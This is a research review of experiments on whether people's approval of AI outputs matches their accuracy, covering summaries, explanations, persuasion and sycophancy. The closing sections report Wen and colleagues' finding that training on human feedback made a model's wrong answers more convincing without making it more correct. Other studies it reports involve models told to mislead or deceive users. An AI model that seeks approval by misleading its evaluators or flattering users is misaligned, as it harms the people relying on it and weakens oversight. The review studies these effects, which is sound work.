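Balepur, Shu and a partly different team had already compared preference with learning in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024). Forty-five students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words. A language model had written two memory aids for each word. A typical aid links a word to a simpler one that sounds similar. For example, one links *benevolent* to *benefit* through the idea of a kind boss who gives employees benefits.

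A student who got a word wrong saw one of the two aids and rated it from one to five. The app then repeated the card until the student typed the right definition, and counted the attempts. A student who got the word right saw both aids and chose the one they thought would help them learn better. The researchers treated the aid that led to fewer attempts on average as more effective.

The aid with the higher ratings was also the more effective one in 50.7% of 73 pairs. The aid that students chose when they saw both was the more effective one in 40.7% of 59 pairs. Guessing would produce a result at least that low about one time in ten. Each pair had fewer than four labels on average, counting ratings, choices and learning results together, so the winner of each pair is even less certain than in the plans experiment.

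Students' ratings of an aid had a correlation of only −0.06 with the number of attempts they went on to need. The correlation would be strongly negative if students could predict their own learning. This analysis doesn't require deciding which aid in each pair was better, but it mixes easy words with hard ones. A good aid for a hard word may take more attempts than a poor aid for an easy word, which could hide some ability to tell good aids from poor ones. The comparison between preferred and rejected plans is stronger evidence because the software assigned the plans at random.

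### Learning, reviewing and working faster

Newer studies compare approval with results over longer periods or on more open-ended work. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement*, randomly assigned students on a graduate robotics course to one of two AI tutors. One responded to requests with questions that led students to reason for themselves, and the other made them improve their request before answering it. Students considered the questioning tutor less efficient, but in the third session those who used it improved more from the pre-test to the post-test.

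It is uncertain whether the questioning tutor improved learning. Brender and colleagues found no difference in learning in the first two sessions. In the third, in which 66 students took part, those with the questioning tutor gained more, but they had scored lower on the first test, so part of their larger gain may be a return to their usual level. They also did worse on the programming tasks in the first session, so their view that the tutor was less efficient had some basis.

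People may also misjudge which safeguards protect them from accepting poor work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

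Software developers can be wrong even about whether help has made them faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with experienced developers working on software they maintained. The developers expected AI to speed them up and afterwards believed that it had, but METR found that they were 19% slower with it. They used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. Their mistaken belief is more relevant here, because they were judging work they had already finished and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

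*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, found the same pattern. Results based on people's perceptions were more positive than objective results. The studies measure productivity in many different ways, so the review can't show how large the gap is for any particular tool.

Approval can also depend on how researchers measure it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an AI-supported version of a worked example favourably, especially for ease of use, but did not clearly learn more from it than from the ordinary version. When they could choose, most chose the ordinary one. A developer would have favoured the AI version based on students' ratings but dropped it based on their choices, and could not have told from either that students learned about as much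 from both versions.

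## Do readers understand the summaries they rate as clear?

Many medical journals publish lay summaries, which are short accounts of studies for readers without medical training. People can find a lay summary pleasant to read and still be unable to say what the researchers did or found. Guo and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether people's ratings show when this happens.

GPT-4 wrote six summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. Four prompts each stressed a single quality: simplicity, coherence, informativeness or faithfulness to the abstract. The fifth stressed all four, and the sixth stressed none. The researchers collected 1,346 complete responses from 150 crowd workers without medical training. Each worker read either the human-written summaries or those from one of the GPT-4 prompts.

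Readers gave GPT-4's versions and the human-written one similar ratings for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, and none of these differences was significant. The version meant to be simple got the lowest average rating for simplicity. The only significant difference was in a fifth rating, for useful background information, where the version meant to be informative scored lower than the human-written one.

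But readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The paper shows accuracy only as bars, without figures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Readability formulas, which use measures such as word and sentence length, scored all six GPT-4 versions as easier to read. The memory test showed no significant difference, although the paper's discussion also reports better recall for the human-written summaries.

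### How ratings can predict understanding but miss a difference

In the same study, people who gave higher ratings also tended to understand more. Among the responses that passed the strictest quality checks, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a comprehension score 0.037 (for simplicity) to 0.048 (for faithfulness) higher. If the score runs from 0 to 1, that is about four or five percentage points. The differences were similar in the full set of responses, from 0.026 to 0.040.

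This can be true even though ratings did not show which version people understood best. Suppose 100 people read a human-written summary and another 100 read a model's summary of the same study. In each group, 50 people call their summary clear and 50 call it unclear.

| Questions answered correctly | Readers who called it clear | Readers who called it unclear | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary | 80% | 70% | 75% |
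| Model's summary | 70% | 60% | 65% |

For both summaries, readers who called the summary clear scored 10 points higher than those who did not. Approval and accuracy therefore agree at the *individual level*, because knowing a person's rating helps predict how much that person understood. They do not agree at the *group level*, because both summaries had a 50% approval rate even though readers of one were 10 points more accurate.

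This pattern can arise because ratings depend on the reader as well as the text. Someone who reads carefully will understand more of either summary and may well find either one clear. The workers in this experiment each saw only one version, so they could not notice that another explained the methods better.

The link between individual readers' ratings and scores was also too weak to show up in averages. If scores on the three questions vary between readers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the correlation between ratings and scores is about 0.15. If the link were equally strong for differences between versions, a version that raised accuracy by 10 points would raise ratings by only about 0.05 standard deviations. With roughly 190 responses per version, chance can move the difference in ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations either way. A developer would need around 6,000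 ratings of each version to have a good chance of detecting the better one. The similar ratings therefore suggest that a few hundred ratings are of little use for choosing between versions, but they don't prove that readers' opinions were unrelated to how understandable each version was.

### How far to trust the result

Only 34.1% of the complete responses passed the strictest checks, partly because of limits on completion time. But judging from the numbers, about a third of responses failed the other check, a question about the summary's main topic. Workers who called themselves experts on a topic had the lowest accuracy and tended to spend less time. Since the researchers had excluded people with medical training, some of these workers were probably just careless.

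The comparison between versions used all 1,346 responses. Careless answers may partly explain why the ratings looked alike, but they would not give human-written summaries an advantage in comprehension unless more of the careless workers happened to read the other versions.

That could have happened, because each version averaged only about 21 readers. If readers' average scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance in who read which version could move the difference between two groups of 21 by about nine points either way. Comparing the human-written version with six others doesn't help much, because the same small group of readers appears in every comparison. If that group was unusually able, its version would tend to beat all six.

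A test before reading would have helped to rule out differences in what readers already knew. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), people scored higher after reading science news articles tuned to help them learn than after reading ordinary ones. But their improvement from before to after reading was not significantly larger with the tuned articles, so some of the difference in scores may have been there from the start.

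The questions may also have favoured one version. A language model, Llama 3, wrote them and the researchers reviewed them, but the paper's account of the method doesn't specify which text the model used. If it used the human-written summary, that summary was more likely to contain the answers.

A larger trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), found no difference in comprehension. It randomly assigned people to read lay summaries of the same three reviews of medical evidence by Cochrane, either written by humans or produced by researchers using ChatGPT. The 228 readers of the AI-assisted summaries scored 88.9% on average, and the 225 readers of the human-written ones scored 89.0%. The 95% interval rules out a gap of more than about two points. Trust was also nearly equal, at 3.98 and 3.91.

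This trial had over ten times as many readers per version, so its results depend much less on which readers happened to get which version. But people had checked the AI-assisted summaries and corrected errors in their numbers, whereas Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4's uncorrected output. The trial also covered only three reviews, and readers did so well that there was little room for either version to score higher than the other. It is good evidence that a model with human checking can match human writers, but weaker evidence about unchecked summaries.

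In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors gave the model's summaries a median readability score two points higher than that of the human-written ones. They only rated the summaries, so the study can't show whether readers understood the model's versions better.

### Summaries written for one reader

A model can also write a different summary for each reader. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and the model then wrote a summary that took account of their questions. After each summary, participants answered comprehension questions and rated the summary on nine qualities from one to five.

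On average, people understood the personalised summaries better, with a comprehension score of 9.83 compared with 9.03 (95% interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with them and 13 did worse. The personalised summaries also got higher ratings on all nine qualities, by 0.29 points on average, with the largest gain for how well they explained unfamiliar ideas. A developer choosing by average ratings would have picked the version that people understood better.

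Yet people who gave higher ratings did not understand more. The correlations between ratings and comprehension were all between −0.08 and 0.08. The earlier experiment had the reverse pattern, with ratings and comprehension agreeing for individuals but not for versions. However, with only 50 people, chance can move a correlation by about 0.28 either way, so these results are compatible with the weak link that Guo and colleagues found.

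It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from personalisation. Participants had discussed the study with a chatbot before they read the personalised summary, and they always read the expert-written summaries first. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 left before the end, and those who stayed may have been keener on the task.

Personalisation may make summaries less reliable. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that five models had added against passages from the medical literature. GPT-5.2's score for factual support fell from 0.64 to 0.51 when it received a profile of the reader. Some of the unsupported explanations may still have been true, because each check used only five passages. Agreement with the abstract fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Qwen3-4B, a small model, also introduced or reinforced biased claims about social groups in 6.5% of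 summaries when it received the profile as a first-person story, but GPT-5.2 never did. Participants had rated the personalised summaries as more faithful than the expert-written ones. They had read different summaries from those in this test, so it is unknown whether they overlooked any errors.

The best model may also depend on how much a person already knows. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated learner whose knowledge changes during a conversation with an AI assistant, and used it to compare nine language models. DeepSeek V4 produced the largest knowledge gains for simulated novices, while Gemini 3.1 Pro served simulated advanced users best. The simulation is only a rough guide to real people. The researchers checked it against 705 conversations with human participants, and its results matched the human results on which of two assistants or teaching styles did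 better in 73% to 74% of comparisons, excluding near-ties.

### When the original is hard to read

Ratings and comprehension agree more often when one text is much harder than the other. An early example is a 2023 experiment on US Supreme Court decisions, reported in *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 summarised 15 well-known cases at the level of a 13-year-old's schoolwork. Each of 120 respondents read one summary for each of about five cases, written either by GPT-4 or by legal professionals for the website Justia. On a standard readability scale, where higher means easier, GPT-4's summaries scored about 65 and Justia's about 30.

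Respondents correctly identified which side the court had favoured about 80% of the time with GPT-4's summaries and 74% of the time overall, which implies a little under 70% with Justia's. Respondents also found GPT-4's summaries clearer, were happier with the level of detail, and were more willing to share them with a friend. People without a college degree preferred GPT-4's summaries by a wider margin.

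This agreement is at the group level, and the test was very easy. Respondents could get the outcome right half the time by guessing, and some will already have known the result of cases such as *Dobbs v. Jackson*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. The only other comprehension question was about the case's area of law, and 96% of answers were right, with no difference between the summaries. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the court's conclusion, which may have made the outcome more obvious without helping readers understand the reasoning. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler summaries can leave out subtleties that matter to lawyers.

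Larger studies of simplified text have found similar agreement. *From complexity to clarity* found that people understood research better from simple texts by GPT than from the complex originals, although language models graded its most important comprehension test. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult passages, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. Readers answered 44.3% of five-option questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers. Readers of the simplified versions also found the task easier and were more confident in their answers.

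But their confidence rose in more subjects than their accuracy did. It increased significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, subjects where the paper does not report notable gains in accuracy. Even with the simplified texts, people got more than half of the questions wrong.

Hospital letters show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, had GPT-4 rewrite invented hospital discharge letters. In a study of 341 adults, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with the rewritten letter and 2 with the original, and median satisfaction was also 4 compared with 2. A second study, of 791 medical and nursing students, also found higher comprehension and satisfaction with the rewritten letter.

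The rewritten letters did not significantly help people in either study identify the date of their follow-up appointment. But when asked whether they could follow the instructions without further explanation, the adults who read the rewritten letter gave a median answer of 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for those who read the original.

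## Do explanations, confident wording and agreement win trust without making people more accurate?

Human-written and model-written summaries differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference caused a gap in readers' comprehension. Other experiments vary one feature of an output, such as whether it includes an explanation, how long it is, how confidently it is worded, or whether it agrees with the user. Each of these features can make people more willing to accept an output.

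The earlier arithmetic for yes-or-no verdicts shows when this makes them more accurate. If c is again the share of right outputs, and a feature raises people's acceptance of right outputs by Δt and of wrong ones by Δf, then

change in reader accuracy = cΔt − (1 − c)Δf

Suppose longer answers make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, readers become 8 points more accurate. If it is right 50% of the time, their accuracy stays the same, and at 30% it falls by 4 points. A feature that raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones improves accuracy no matter how often the model is right.

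### Explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people fact-check 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true, and all came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A third group saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, which the model wrote after receiving the same passages.

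People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. They spent about one minute on each claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the next table separates those claims from the rest. It also includes a group that saw both the explanation and the passages, and another that saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

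| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People shown an explanation accepted 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. Compared with no help, the explanation made them 26 percentage points more accurate when ChatGPT was right and 14 points less accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, explanations improve accuracy over no help if the model is right more than about 35% of the time, but they are better than the passages only if it is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, only slightly above the second threshold. Each group had only 16 people, so these thresholds are rough.

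Access to the passages raised the accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts from 59.5% to 78%, but it also helped wrong explanations look credible. Some people said they trusted an explanation because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. A genuine quotation similarly supported the wrong answer about the Belphins.

Showing people the passages as well as the explanation did not solve the problem. Their accuracy on ChatGPT's errors was 43% instead of 35%, a difference that could easily be chance, and they took slightly longer than people who had only the passages. When people saw arguments for both sides, they accepted fewer errors but also doubted right answers, because ChatGPT could often produce a plausible argument for the wrong side. Based on the figures in the table, accuracy at ChatGPT's actual error rate would be about 69% with both arguments and 76% with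 a single explanation.

In about 41% of the cases where people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they relied on a contradiction in it. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, New York. A more coherent model might therefore have misled people more often.

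The study measured approval by whether people adopted ChatGPT's verdict, and did not ask them to rate the explanations. People were less confident in their own judgements with the explanations than with the passages, so they can follow an explanation without feeling especially sure.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict it supports. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

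A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, explanations were less persuasive when the reason given did not support the verdict, even if the reason was true. People noticed some faulty reasoning that they could check without knowing the facts, as they did with ChatGPT's contradictions.

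Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's beliefs more than right ones did. This doesn't show that false reasons are more convincing in themselves, because people who already hold the right belief have less room to move towards it. The study used its measure of trust in the AI system to predict who would follow wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether explanations increased trust. At least one of the paper's trivia examples is also wrong. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The main results are for headlines, so an error in the trivia answers would not affect them.

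### Length and confident wording

An explanation can also make an answer seem more reliable simply by being long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users normally don't see.

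The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The internal confidence of the three models they tested gave 75% to 78%, but people's confidence after reading the models' ordinary explanations gave only 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

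In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, and the shortest, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," had about nine. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest.

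Confident wording also raised people's confidence, but this can be useful if the wording reflects the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when people answered multiple-choice questions themselves, they were no more accurate.

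A reader who knows nothing about a subject should sometimes choose a model's answer even after an honest warning that it is probably wrong. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives its chosen answer a 30% probability. The other three options share the remaining 70%, or about 23% each, so the model's answer is still the best choice. If there were only two options, the reader should choose the other one, which would have a 70% chance of being right.

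The readers in this experiment knew very little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better information about the model's confidence would be more useful to people who, unlike these readers, could look up the doubtful answers or decline to answer.

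### Confident persuaders

People may respond differently when a model argues with them directly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

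| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Those who heard from a persuader chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's greater persuasiveness did not make people more accurate overall, because it raised accuracy on right answers by less than it lowered accuracy on wrong ones. At these rates, people would do better with Claude than with a human persuader only if both argued for the right answer more than about 62% of the time.

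Claude's messages were longer than the human ones and contained more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used these words often. In the researchers' statistical model, Claude's greater use of them accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of its advantage. Message length made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other language features.

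Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign how confident the messages sounded, so their study is weaker evidence about wording than the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used words of complete certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. It still misled people. Their accuracy was 75.3% when they answered alone, but fell to 57.8% when the model argued for the wrong answer and rose to 83.6% when it argued for the right one.

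With each further question, quiz takers became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, but they did not become clearly less likely to follow it when it argued for a right one. The study measured whether people adopted answers and did not separately ask how much they trusted each persuader.

### Agreement with the user

A model can also win approval by telling people they are right, which is known as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to an AI model about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated its responses as better and trusted it more. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These results measure approval but not reader accuracy, because people often can't agree on who is right in a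 quarrel.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, measured accuracy with a puzzle that has a definite answer. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. Over three rounds, participants proposed a rule, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people start with a narrower one, such as numbers that increase by two.

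If the chatbot picks an example because it fits the person's guess, such as 8-10-12, the example seems to confirm the guess even though it also fits the real rule. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person will become too confident in their guess if they mistake such examples for random ones.

Suppose a person thinks that "even numbers increasing by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and considers only numbers up to 20. The first rule allows eight sets of three numbers, while the second allows 1,000, counting different orders and repeated numbers. If the person assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the sets that fit the rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times more likely under the first rule. Seeing it once should raise their confidence in that rule from 50% to over 99%. A set actually drawn at random from the even numbers would break the first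 rule 99.2% of the time, showing the person that this rule was wrong.

The experiment gave similar results. The table shows how many people found the rule with each chatbot and how their confidence changed on a scale from 0 to 100. All the chatbots were based on GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
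| Broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot made people more confident but left most of them wrong. Random examples made people far less confident and about five times as likely to find the rule. More people left before giving a final confidence rating in the random group (16%) than in the group whose examples fitted their guesses (2%), but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in how many people found the rule.

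Another chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose. With it, 11.8% of people found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the friendly tone. The difference between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them could also be due to chance, so disagreement alone may not help much. The experiment shows a gap between confidence and accuracy, but Batista and Griffiths do not report how people rated the chatbots, so it does not show whether people preferred the one that misled them.

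*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment, measured both performance and approval. Twenty-four students tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot supported the student's mistaken ideas, and the other corrected them. The researchers scored the programs on how well they classified new data, balancing missed cases against false alarms. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the one that agreed.

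The students' ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly. Only seven students described a difference related to sycophancy, and half noticed no difference. Some blamed their own questions for the agreeable chatbot's poor advice.

In other ratings, however, students said that their program had improved more with the chatbot that corrected them, and that this chatbot gave them more alternative ideas. Asking about the result was therefore more informative than asking about the chatbot. The study also had only 24 students, so the similar helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that people liked both chatbots equally.

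Students judged 12 statements about the program before and after using each chatbot. The chatbot that corrected them raised their confidence in true beliefs relative to false ones, but it did not significantly increase the number of statements they judged correctly.

In the experiment, another model that had seen the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them on to both chatbots. Without this help, an ordinary chatbot may be wrong when it disagrees with a user, so the results show the value of accurate correction rather than of disagreement in general.

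### Trust in advisers that mislead

People can give better ratings to a model that leads them away from the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed average beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective.

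People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and afterwards reported greater trust in AI. Here, people approved more of the output that made their beliefs less accurate. But arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the misleading conversation.

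Feedback can help people learn which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. About half of the students had originally answered that question correctly.

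Students learned the correct answer after each discussion in one experiment, but never in another. The table shows how often students in each experiment switched to the model's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Model's record in the first four discussions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

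Four wrong answers reduced the model's influence only when students received feedback, and even then most students still followed the model. Students who received feedback also rated the consistently wrong model as less reliable than the consistently right one (2.5 compared with 4.1 out of 7).

Without feedback, the reliability ratings were closer, at 3.9 and 4.5, and the difference could be due to chance. But even these students noticed that the consistently right model made fewer errors, so their ratings partly reflected its accuracy. This did not affect whether they followed it in the fifth discussion.

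Students judged arguments better when they already had a firm opinion on the question. In the first discussion, across both experiments, a model that disagreed with students persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. For the fifth discussion, the researchers chose questions that students had little confidence about, and the model was not clearly more persuasive when it was right. Prior knowledge can therefore help people separate good arguments from bad ones, but the people who most need advice are likely to have less of that knowledge.

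A third experiment tested whether the model could talk students out of answers they knew well. The experiment randomly assigned feedback and ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always supported the wrong answer. After a conversation, 42% of students switched to it, compared with 17% when the model stated the wrong answer without giving reasons.

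Among students who had conversations, feedback reduced the influence of the consistently wrong model, which persuaded 21% of them with feedback and 48% without it. But feedback increased the influence of the model that had been right four times, which persuaded 67% of students to abandon a correct answer with feedback and 38% without it.

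## Does training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

In most of the experiments on persuasion, researchers told the model which answer to defend or how to treat the user. Developers who train a model on human feedback give it no such instructions, but the training could still make wrong answers harder to recognise if people reward answers that sound convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this by showing people outputs from the same model before and after training. They called this possible effect *U-sophistry*, short for "unintended sophistry".

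Their experiment is still the most direct test of this question, but other researchers later found serious faults in the training. The two groups disagree about how far the results apply to ordinary RLHF.

### Three sources of reward

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. They first trained it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 8,525 questions, in two runs with different reward models.

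The *specialised* reward model learned from human judgements, taken from the study by Khan and colleagues, of answers and arguments about these stories. The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies. The general model is closer to ordinary practice, since developers rarely have thousands of human judgements about one narrow task.

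The programming task used DeepSeek-Coder, a model of similar size, and problems from the APPS collection. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers used a simple rule instead. They based it on a pilot study in which people checked a program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 to any other. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

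The stand-in's scores correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. A program's actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. The stand-in was therefore a fairly good imitation of human approval, but the reward for programs used no human feedback. People supplied only the evaluations before and after training.

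### Who judged the outputs

The researchers hired 45 people to judge answers about the stories and kept 35 after a practice round. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and all were native English speakers. The practice round removed people who were very inaccurate or who simply agreed with the model's arguments. A similar round for judging the programs kept 10 of 20 students and removed those who wrote careless tests or submitted comments that looked written by ChatGPT. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to mislead than typical crowd workers, at least at first.

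Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. The model was right both before and after training on 100 of the questions, wrong both times on another 100, and right only once on the remaining 50. The researchers weighted the verdicts so that the overall rates reflected how common each kind of question was. Because some verdicts count for more than others, these rates are less precise than 250 questions would suggest.

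### More approval, less accuracy

The table shows what changed after training. Wen and colleagues give exact changes in approval, and describe the changes in correctness as very small.

| | Stories, specialised reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Output correctness | little change | down 1.8 points | little change |
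| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three settings, the model barely improved, but people approved of more outputs and made more mistakes in judging them. After the model was trained with the specialised reward, evaluators of its answers to the story questions were right only 41.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

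The earlier arithmetic for yes-or-no verdicts also shows where the extra approval came from. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, reader accuracy fell by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. The change in the share of all outputs that were wrong but accepted is then

(change in approval − change in accuracy − change in correctness) / 2 = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points

Answers that were both right and accepted account for the remaining 0.1 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If correctness did not change for programs, the same calculation gives a rise of about 14 points in the share that were wrong but accepted, and no rise in the share that were right and accepted. For the specialised reward, it gives a rise of about 11 points in wrong answers accepted and a fall of five points in right answers accepted.

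The false acceptance rates in the table come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The story questions had only two options, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed. The increases of about 24 points therefore came from the arguments.

The 18-point increase is harder to interpret because programs can be wrong in different ways. If training made faulty programs closer to correct, people would miss more of the faults even if the programs had not otherwise become misleading.

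Each false acceptance rate is probably based on about 100 questions, because Wen and colleagues collected 150 hours of evaluations, roughly the time needed to judge each output once. If so, chance could move each increase by about 13 points in either direction. All three increases are larger than that, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than reported.

### Chance and effort

To check whether a few unusually gullible evaluators could have produced these results, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after the model's training. With the specialised reward, 71% of evaluators made more mistakes on outputs from after training, and with the general reward, 76% did. For programs, nine of the ten evaluators did. The average increase was statistically significant in each setting, though only just for programs (p = 0.049), which had few evaluators.

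A lack of effort is unlikely to explain why people missed more errors in the outputs from after training. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Their effort on the story questions can't be compared by time, because they used the full three minutes for outputs from both before and after training.

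Evaluators were also more confident in some of their mistakes. After the model's training, they more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence when the question was about a story. With programs, most of the increase in accepted wrong answers was at 75% confidence. The researchers suggest that programmers know how easily they can miss a fault, so they rarely say they are certain a program is correct.

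### What made the errors harder to spot

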